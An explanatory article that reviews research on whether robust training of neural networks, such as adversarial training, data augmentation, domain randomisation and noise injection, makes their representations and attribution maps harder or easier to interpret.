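# Does training for robustness make neural representations harder to interpret?

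## Robust training and the meanings of "interpretable"

Robust training means training a neural network so that it keeps working when something alters its inputs or its internal activations. Engineers use it because ordinary networks are fragile. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may fail when fog is added to the same photograph, or when the pixels change too slightly for a person to see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability research as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. A developer who has to vouch for a network would like it to be both robust and interpretable, so it matters whether robust training makes a network harder to interpret.

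Published answers to this question seem to conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers against deliberately chosen distortions and concluded that the resulting representations align better with human perception. In a later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) relayed the view that robust networks are easier for people to understand, but as a hypothesis that still needed confirming. But in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) compared robot-arm controllers trained with and without randomised visuals and reported "more robust, entangled representations", which sound harder to interpret.

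Much of the conflict between the studies comes from differences in what "robust training" and "interpretable" mean. The studies used different kinds of robust training and different criteria for calling a representation clear or tangled. These meanings need to be distinguished before any experiment can count as evidence about a tradeoff.

### Neurons, representations and features

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and puts the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest case layer $t$ computes

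$$z_t = h_t(z_{t-1};\theta_t), \qquad z_0 = x,$$

where $x$ is the input and $\theta_t$ stands for the layer's weights. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score decides the label.

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of that input. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. A layer with 768 neurons represents a picture as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron.

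A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel or a sentence is in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation vector as the sum $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and $w_i$ is its direction. The direction may lie along one neuron's axis, so that only this neuron carries the feature, or it may involve hundreds of neurons. Ordinary training only reduces the output error, so either arrangement is possible.

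### Four families of robust training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network's output for input $x$ gets further from the correct answer $y$. Robust training changes the loss that is averaged.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. A cat rotated by ten degrees is still a cat, so the network trains on the rotated picture with the label "cat". The objective, which Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, analyse in detail, averages the loss over random transformations $g$ of each of the $m$ examples:

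$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[L(\theta,\, g x_i,\, y_i)\big]$$

In practice the programmer samples a few transformations per example, because averaging over all of them would take too long. The programmer uses knowledge of the task to choose the transformations. For example, rotating an image by 180 degrees doesn't change whether it shows a cat, but it makes a handwritten 6 look like a 9. If training succeeds, the network's output becomes invariant to the transformations, meaning that it stays the same when they are applied to the input. The network's internal representations may not be invariant, because an early layer can record the cat's angle as long as a later layer discards it.

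Domain randomisation takes the same idea into a simulator, where robots can practise cheaply but where nothing looks or moves quite as it does in reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated tabletops with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. They reasoned that with enough variety the real world might appear as "just another variation". For an agent that acts, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the goal as the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the best average result over simulators $M$ drawn at random:

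$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[V_M^{\pi}\big]$$

Here $V_M^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in simulator $M$. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) clearly distinguishes the method from augmentation. Augmentation can only edit an existing observation, whereas a simulator lets the programmer change the scene being observed.

Randomising colours and randomising physics may well have opposite effects on a representation. How a robot should move depends on friction but not on the colour of a wall, so a good agent can ignore the colour. Chen and colleagues stress that the optimal policy generally needs memory, which lets an agent work out from its first movements what kind of simulator it is in and adapt. An agent that adapts to friction in this way has to represent it somewhere.

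Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most damaging one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The set $S$ contains the perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for this picture and these weights. The minimum outside is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this change. The model should still classify a cat photograph as "cat" when a faint, carefully computed pattern is laid over it.

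No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so the attack is a search, and the usual search is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the allowed set. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The algorithm moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, returns any pixel that has gone past the limit to the nearest permitted value, and repeats:

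$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$\Pi$ denotes that return to the allowed set. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. After some number of steps, the training program updates the weights using the altered picture instead of the original. The search can miss the worst case, so a network that withstands this attack may still fail against a better one. A variant called latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of an inner layer instead of the pixels.

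Noise injection adds random numbers to the inputs or activations during training. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, study the version that adds Gaussian noise at every layer except the last:

$$\tilde{h}_k = \hat{h}_k + \epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2 I)$$

The vector $\hat{h}_k$ holds the activations that layer $k$ computes from the already noisy layer below it, and $\sigma_k$ sets the strength of the noise. An engineer might add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every activation during training and switch it off when the network is used. Camuto and colleagues show that, for a squared-error loss, the noise acts mainly as an extra penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \lVert J_k \rVert^2$ averaged over the inputs, where $J_k$ collects the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations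 of layer $k$. Training with noise thus favours networks whose outputs change slowly when their activations change. Dropout is a related way of adding noise, and its most common variant, which *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) analyses, sets randomly chosen activations to zero.

### Average case and worst case

Adversarial training differs from the rest in the kind of robustness it aims at. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the distinction into two formulas. For a classifier $f$ and a range of ordinary corruptions $c$, such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow or fog, average-case robustness is

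$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big],$$

the chance of a correct label after a typical corruption. Worst-case robustness is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert < b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

the accuracy that remains when an attacker tailors a perturbation, smaller than some budget $b$, to this particular classifier. Data augmentation, domain randomisation and noise injection all optimise an average over changes that nobody chose with the network in view.

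A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues helps explain why this could matter for what a network represents. The task is to guess a label, +1 or −1, from one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is a random number that leans slightly towards the label, with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time, and ordinary training will rely on it.

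Adding independent random noise of size 0.08 to every feature barely affects the classifier, because the noise also cancels in the average. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 can push them all in the same direction. This turns the lean of +0.04 into −0.04, and the same classifier is now wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature has a value of +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 can't flip its sign. Adversarial training therefore shifts the classifier onto the strong feature, even though this limits accuracy to 95%. Training with random noise of the same size doesn't cause this shift, because the noise does so little to the original classifier. Real images are not this simple, but the example shows why a finding about adversarial training may not apply to augmentation or noise, or vice versa.

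### Five meanings of "interpretable"

The oldest way to interpret a network is to look for the parts of the input that mattered. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. Some methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. In this sense, a network is interpretable if its maps are both clear and faithful. A clear map shows something a person recognises, such as the outline of a dog, while a faithful map correctly describes what the network uses. The plain gradient is faithful in a narrow sense, because it gives the exact response to very small changes, but it often looks like static. A map can also be clear but wrong. For instance, covering a patch with a grey square may add what looks like a grey object to the scene, so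 that the map partly records the network's response to the square. If robust training makes gradients show recognisable shapes, which researchers call perceptually aligned gradients, the maps have become clearer, but whether they have also become more faithful must be tested separately.

Other researchers look inside the network at single neurons. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, or they use activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels by gradient steps until the neuron's activation is high. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of language networks in which researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. A network full of such neurons is interpretable in the sense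 that people can tell what its individual neurons respond to.

A third property, superposition, concerns the whole layer. It means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so feature directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, in which a readout tuned to one feature also picks up others. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) distinguishes superposition, a property of a layer, from polysemanticity, a property of a neuron. A network with two neurons is enough to show that the two properties differ, though people often treat them as the same.

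Suppose a crowded network represents three features with those two neurons, which can take negative values. Suppose also that a rotated network represents only two features but places them diagonally. The table lists the activations each feature produces.

| Feature | Crowded: neuron 1 | Crowded: neuron 2 | Rotated: neuron 1 | Rotated: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
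| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Snow | 0 | −1 | absent | absent |

The crowded network is in superposition. On a photograph of a car in snow, wheels and snow cancel, so neuron 2's activation is zero, just as it would be if neither were present. Neuron 1 is still perfectly readable because it responds only to whiskers. In the rotated network, the two feature directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Adding the two activations recovers whiskers exactly, and subtracting them recovers wheels. But both neurons now respond to both features. If robust training turned the crowded network into the rotated one, perhaps because an attacker could exploit snow as a cue, a researcher measuring overlap would report a gain in interpretability, while a colleague inspecting neurons would report a loss. Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions because a rotation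 alone can make neurons polysemantic.

The main tool for finding feature directions that do not line up with neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

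Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the entries of $f$ weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many entries at once, so that most are zero on any one input. For example, the autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rewrites the 768 activations for an image patch as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 8,192. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) presents this option alongside the penalised form. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction, which a researcher labels by looking at the inputs that make the corresponding entry of $f$ large.

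The candidates are estimates, and an autoencoder may split one of the network's features across several entries. Raw reconstruction error can also mislead when comparing a robust network with an ordinary one, because it depends on the size of the activations, which robust training may change. The aircraft study uses explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, because it does not depend on scale.

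A fourth sense of "interpretable" comes from the study of underlying factors. A scene has a shape, a position, a colour and a light source, and a disentangled representation encodes each in a separate part, so that dimming the light changes only the part that encodes light. Dai and colleagues use "entangled" differently in the robot-arm study. Their score compares distances between representations from the same test condition with distances between representations from different conditions. The score is high when the conditions mix thoroughly, and they interpret a high score as a sign that the network is largely invariant to whatever distinguishes the conditions. A controller that ignores lighting would therefore score as highly entangled across lighting conditions even if it stored the position and shape of its target in separate places. So a high score is compatible with the claim that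 robust image classifiers are easier to read. It does point to a different drawback, because an observer cannot tell from an invariant layer what the lighting was.

In the last sense, a network is interpretable if somebody can do something useful with its representation. An engineer might plant a flaw, for example by training a classifier to call any picture with a small yellow sticker "ambulance", and then give the network to an analyst who doesn't know about the sticker. The measure is how often the analyst, or an automatic tool, finds the flaw. Barez and colleagues list work built around proxy tasks like this one as pragmatic interpretability. This sense has an advantage over the other four because a planted flaw does affect the output, and any answer can be checked against it. A tidy representation may not affect the output. Shi and colleagues point out, for example, that a feature people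 can describe well in words need not be one the network uses.

Such tests are hard to run fairly. The score depends on the analyst and the tool as well as the network, and artificial flaws may be easier to spot than accidental ones. Comparing robust with ordinary training also requires the same flaw, at the same strength, in both networks. Robust training could weaken the flaw, and the analyst could then miss it even if the network were no harder to interpret.

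## Whether gradients and attribution maps become clearer and truer

Guided backpropagation, a method for drawing attribution maps, can produce a map that is clear but not faithful to the network's decision. It computes a gradient but sets the negative values to zero at every layer on the way back to the pixels, which produces a crisp drawing of the object in the photograph. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite a proof that this procedure partly reconstructs the input image. That reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision, so an analyst could see the outline of a dog even if the network did not rely on the dog.

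Pictures and similarity scores can show whether robust training makes attribution maps clearer. To test whether it also makes them more faithful, an experimenter has to remove the pixels a map marks and measure the effect on the model's output, or build images in which the relevant pixels are known in advance.

### The input gradient in robust classifiers

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for a class, the gradient lists one derivative per pixel:

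$$g(x) = \nabla_x f(x), \qquad f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g(x)\cdot\delta$$

If the derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel's brightness is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.002. Some studies instead take the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the class scores.

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST handwritten digits, small CIFAR-10 photographs and a subset of the larger ImageNet photographs. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other structures that people notice, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping for display.

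Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradient for many steps, changing a picture to raise the loss as much as possible within a large limit on the size of the change. For the ImageNet networks trained against changes of Euclidean length 1, the limit was 40. Pictures altered to fool a standard network looked like noisy copies of the original, while pictures altered to fool a robust one often looked like members of another class. The evidence was visual, and they called their experiments "only exploratory".

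Adversarial training isn't the only way to get this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image-changing experiment with randomised smoothing. This method classifies an image by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of it:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

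The averaging allows a proof that the predicted class stays constant within some distance of $x$, which nobody can do for a large adversarially trained network. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images, estimated each gradient from 20 noise samples, and used the gradients to alter photographs towards randomly chosen classes. The resulting images resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Strong noise tended to produce a single object, while weak noise tended to scatter parts of the object across the image.

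Some of this gain in clarity may come from averaging alone, because the comparison with a standard network changed both the training and the averaging. The gradient of the smoothed network is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, $\nabla \hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$. An attribution method called SmoothGrad computes the same average for ordinary networks to clean up their maps.

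A network also needs very little robustness to have clear gradients. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks of different strengths. The weakest attack could shift each pixel by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels. The network trained against it already had gradients that followed the objects, and it classified 90.95% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.88% for the standard network. Under an attack of 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 4.53%. A network trained at 8 levels was 47.37% accurate under that attack, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 87.25%.

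Aggarwal and colleagues also used maps to draw boxes around birds in photographs, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with one drawn by a person. A standard network's maps gave a correct box for 60.4% of the photographs. Three adversarially trained networks did better, but their scores fell as the attacks used in training got stronger, from 77.9% to 74.6% to 69.9%.

Recent work extends the link between gradients and robustness to models that combine images and text. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 38 systems, including image classifiers, models that match images with captions, and large models that answer questions about a picture. For a question-answering model, they took the gradient of the loss on the model's own answer. They reduced both the picture and its gradient to binary edge maps and measured how well the two agreed. Ranking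 pairs of models by these scores gave the same order of robustness as direct attacks 83.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement fell substantially when they shuffled the positions of the gradient values without changing the values, so the spatial pattern matters. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that researchers can generate recognisable pictures by following the gradients of an adversarially trained CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. Both findings concern how gradients look, and a gradient that follows the edges in a picture may still mark edges that have no bearing on the answer.

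### Why robust gradients resemble the data

Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images lie on or near a thin, curved surface in the space of all combinations, and researchers call this surface the data manifold. Moving along it turns one plausible image into another, for instance by tilting a dog's head, while moving away from it adds patterns that no camera would produce.

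*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that robust training mainly removes a network's sensitivity to changes that leave the surface formed by plausible images. The gradient then has to point along the surface, so it looks like a plausible change to an image.

Suppose every image lies on the line $x = s\,u$ with $u = (0.8,\,0.6)$. One class has $s = 1$, the other has $s = -1$, and the network should output $s$. Let $n = (-0.6,\,0.8)$ be the direction perpendicular to the line. A linear network $f(x) = w\cdot x$ has weights that can always be split into two parts:

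$$w = a\,u + b\,n$$

On a real image the output is $f(su) = as$, because $n$ and $u$ are perpendicular. So $b$ has no effect on the output for any real image, but it does affect the attribution map, because the network's input gradient is $w$.

Ordinary training reduces the squared error $(f(x)-s)^2$. Each gradient step changes $w$ by a multiple of an image $x$, and every image lies along $u$. Training therefore moves $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at its random starting value. If $b$ started at 3, the final gradient is $w = (-1,\,3)$. The second pixel then looks three times as important as the first on the map, and brightening the first pixel seems to be evidence against the $s=1$ class, even though both pixels are brighter in that class.

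Now let an attacker add any change $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$. The most harmful change points along $w$ or directly against it and shifts the output by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so the loss under attack is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-s\big)^2 = \Big(|a-1| + \epsilon\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\Big)^2$$

Any nonzero $b$ makes this larger and brings no benefit, so the best solution has $b=0$. With $b=0$ and $a$ between 0 and 1, the bracket equals $1-(1-\epsilon)a$. For $\epsilon<1$ it is smallest at $a=1$, where the gradient is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, exactly along the line of the data. For $\epsilon>1$ the attacker can push images past the midpoint between the classes. The best solution is $a=0$, so the network outputs zero for every input and its gradient is zero everywhere.

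In this example, training with random noise gives the gradient the same direction as adversarial training does. Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel makes the average loss $(a-1)^2+\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)$, which is smallest at $b=0$ and $a=1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Noise and attack had very different effects in the earlier example with many weak features because each weak feature carried information about the label. Here the direction $n$ carries no information about the label, so even a mild penalty stops the model from using it. This may be why weak adversarial training is enough to make gradients cleaner.

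Srinivas and colleagues generalise the example with two ratios. One is the share of a network's response to small random noise that comes from the part of the noise leaving the manifold. The other is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. They prove that the two are equal as the noise shrinks to zero:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\delta_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\delta)-f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\lVert g - Pg\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

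$P$ projects a vector onto the directions along the manifold, and $\delta_{\text{off}}$ is $\delta$ minus its projection. In the two-pixel example, both sides equal $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.9 before robust training and 0 after. The general proof works because any smooth function is nearly linear for tiny changes in its input.

The theorem doesn't show that robust training makes deep networks insensitive to changes off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this informally and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof. They reason that a penalty on sensitivity conflicts with the classification loss along the manifold, where a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, but not off the manifold, so training should remove sensitivity there first.

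Their experiments fit the argument. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with adversarial training, randomised smoothing or a penalty on the gradient's size. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. At higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

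They measured clarity without human judges by comparing each gradient with the direction in which an image-generating model would change the picture to make it more probable. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and then declined. The decline matches the case $\epsilon>1$ in the two-pixel example and may also explain why Aggarwal and colleagues got worse maps of birds from the strongest adversarial training than from the weakest.

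Kim and colleagues had already found support for this account with a different method. They used a generative model to estimate how far adversarial images lie from the manifold. Images made to fool adversarially trained networks were closer to it than images made to fool standard networks, and they were closer still when the networks had been trained against stronger attacks.

A map can stay near the manifold and still not be useful, because the background of a photograph also varies in natural ways. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the parts of an image that carry information about the label from distractors, which carry none. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on distractors. To test whether trained networks come close to this, they added an uninformative letter "A" to pictures of digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network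 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

### Whether clearer gradients are also more faithful

The standard network's gradient in the two-pixel example, $(-1,\,3)$, is faithful in the narrow sense that it exactly describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels. But it is misleading about how the pixels of real images contribute to the answer, because its largest component lies in a direction in which real images never vary. Tests of faithfulness usually address the pixels' contribution, by checking whether those with the largest gradients also matter most for classification.

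Remove and Retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution map by blanking out the pixels it ranks highest and training a new network on the altered images. If the map marked the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. Without retraining, accuracy could fall just because the network has never seen images with holes in them. Keep and Retrain blanks out the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good map should leave the new network's accuracy high.

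Kim and colleagues applied both tests to CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks of increasing strength. The attacks limited either the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. For each map, they blanked out 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained three new networks at each level. A map's score was the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for randomly chosen pixels. Scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the plain gradient in the Keep and Retrain test when the training attacks limited the Euclidean length.

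Networks with higher faithfulness scores almost always had lower accuracy on clean images, apart from the same exception. So although weak adversarial training can give a gradient that looks right with almost no loss of accuracy, the larger gains in faithfulness in Kim and colleagues' tests came with attacks strong enough to reduce accuracy.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison more direct. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient, then made one dataset containing only the top $k$ per cent of pixels and another containing only the bottom $k$ per cent. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the accuracies:

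$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

Standard ResNets, a common type of image network, had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that their gradients were worse than a random ranking. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores, and stronger training attacks increased them. The results for simpler networks varied. On photographs of house numbers, standard networks had positive scores, but robust ones scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher when $k$ was 10%. On pictures of clothing, the standard networks' gradients were mostly no better than random. Standard data augmentation alone didn't make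 the standard ResNets' gradients faithful, since Shah and colleagues had used it to train all of these networks.

Retraining measures how well a new network can predict the label from the remaining pixels, but the original network may have used different information. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If a map follows the outline of a horse, a new network may recognise the horse from the shape of the hole.

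Shah and colleagues dealt with this by building images in which they knew which part was relevant. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is unrelated to the class. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their answers, so both must have relied on the digit.

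The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. This is the strongest evidence here that robust training can make a map more faithful as well as clearer, because it doesn't depend on a retrained network or on anyone's impression of the map, although the task was very simple.

Shah and colleagues traced the standard networks' error to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the relevant feature appears in other images. When they put the digit in the top block of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only that block. For simplified data where the signal can appear in any of several positions, they also proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network can classify every image correctly and still have an equally large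 gradient at every one of them. In a small simulation with five possible positions, a standard network showed this pattern, while an adversarially trained network's gradient highlighted only the position that held the signal.

They do not establish how robust training stops the leakage. One plausible explanation is that a standard network detects digits in both blocks, so a faint trace of a digit in the uninformative block would shift its score. An attacker could exploit that sensitivity, so adversarial training would penalise it.

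A map should also stay much the same when nothing important changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training improved this stability by one measure and worsened it by another. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the image changed the maps less after adversarial training, but relative output stability, a score where lower is better, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. That score also worsened on the two other datasets they tested. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels, raising an index of concentration from 0.49 to 0.68.

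This score divides the change in the map by the change in the network's class scores. Robust training is supposed to make the class scores change less, so the ratio can get worse even when the maps change no more than before. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that robust networks have less reliable maps. Bhusal and colleagues treat it as a real drawback, and they reduced the score by blurring the activations of an early layer during adversarial training. It fell from 13.12 to 11.77 on pictures of clothing but barely improved for plain gradients on CIFAR-10. In a user study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is evidence about how the maps look rather than about what the networks use.

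### Image mixing and the problem of occlusion

Some forms of data augmentation appear to have the opposite effect. Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, studied methods that combine training images. The best known, Mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

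With $\lambda = 0.7$, a training image might be a cat with a faint dog laid over it, labeled "70% cat, 30% dog". CutMix replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another and divides the label according to area. SaliencyMix is similar but chooses a piece that stands out visually, and RecursiveMix pastes in images that are already mixtures. PixMix blends a photograph with abstract patterns such as fractals and leaves the label unchanged.

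All five training methods improved accuracy on ImageNet, from 76.3% for a standard network to between 77.4% and 79.2%. But their maps were worse at locating objects. Averaged over five attribution methods, 55.9% of the standard network's attribution fell inside the box a person had drawn around the object, compared with 47.6% to 53.0% for the image-mixing networks. This measures agreement with people, and attribution outside the box may still be accurate, because a network might have good reason to use the background.

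Won and colleagues based their measure of faithfulness on a deletion test. They divided each image into small squares and replaced them one by one with a constant colour, starting with the square the map ranked lowest. If the map is faithful, the class score should stay high until the important squares are replaced, so a larger area under the score curve indicates a more faithful map.

The test was designed to compare different maps of the same network, and it is misleading when the networks differ. A network that can recognise a half-covered cat will keep a high score whichever squares disappear first, so even a meaningless map of it will seem faithful. Networks trained on images with pasted patches tend to be good at recognising partly covered objects. Across the six ImageNet networks, the deletion score correlated at 0.87 with robustness to covering squares in random order.

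Won and colleagues corrected for this by subtraction. They repeated the deletion in five random orders for each image, averaged the results, and subtracted this curve from the one that followed the map. The area that remains, which they call Inter-Model Deletion, measures how much better the map's order is than a random one:

$$\text{score} = \int \big[f(x^{\,i}_{\text{map}}) - f(x^{\,i}_{\text{random}})\big]\,di$$

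Here $x^{\,i}$ is the image after $i$ squares have been replaced. The correction changed the correlation with occlusion robustness from 0.87 to −0.19 on ImageNet and from 0.51 to −0.02 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the scores, averaged over five attribution methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10: map order | CIFAR-10: random order | CIFAR-10: corrected | ImageNet: map order | ImageNet: random order | ImageNet: corrected |
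|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.4 | 29.9 | 27.5 | 68.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Mixup | 44.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 68.5 | 18.7 | 49.8 |
| CutMix | 51.8 | 36.2 | 15.7 | 65.4 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| SaliencyMix | 52.4 | 34.5 | 18.0 | 66.3 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| RecursiveMix | 52.3 | 32.8 | 19.5 | 73.8 | 21.2 | 52.6 |
| PixMix | 64.1 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 76.1 | 27.2 | 48.9 |

The paper reports an average of 63.14 for the standard ImageNet network in map order, but the five underlying values average 68.14, which also agrees with the corrected score.

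The correction mattered most for PixMix, which seemed to have the most faithful maps on both datasets but fell below the standard network once the scores were corrected. Much of its apparent advantage came from its resistance to covered squares. On CIFAR-10, all five methods reduced the corrected score, and Mixup reduced it by more than half. On ImageNet, the losses were smaller, and RecursiveMix's slight advantage was not statistically significant.

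Subtraction may overcorrect, though. If a network's score stays high under random deletion, even a perfect map can't improve on it by much. One way to allow for this is to divide the corrected score by the room left for improvement (100 minus the random-order score, if the maximum is 100). PixMix then scores slightly higher than the standard network on CIFAR-10 (0.40 against 0.39) and clearly higher on ImageNet (0.67 against 0.62). Mixup still scores far lower than the standard network on CIFAR-10 (0.18) but only slightly lower on ImageNet (0.61). CutMix and SaliencyMix remain below the standard network on both datasets, so the evidence that they make maps less faithful is firmer than the evidence that PixMix does.

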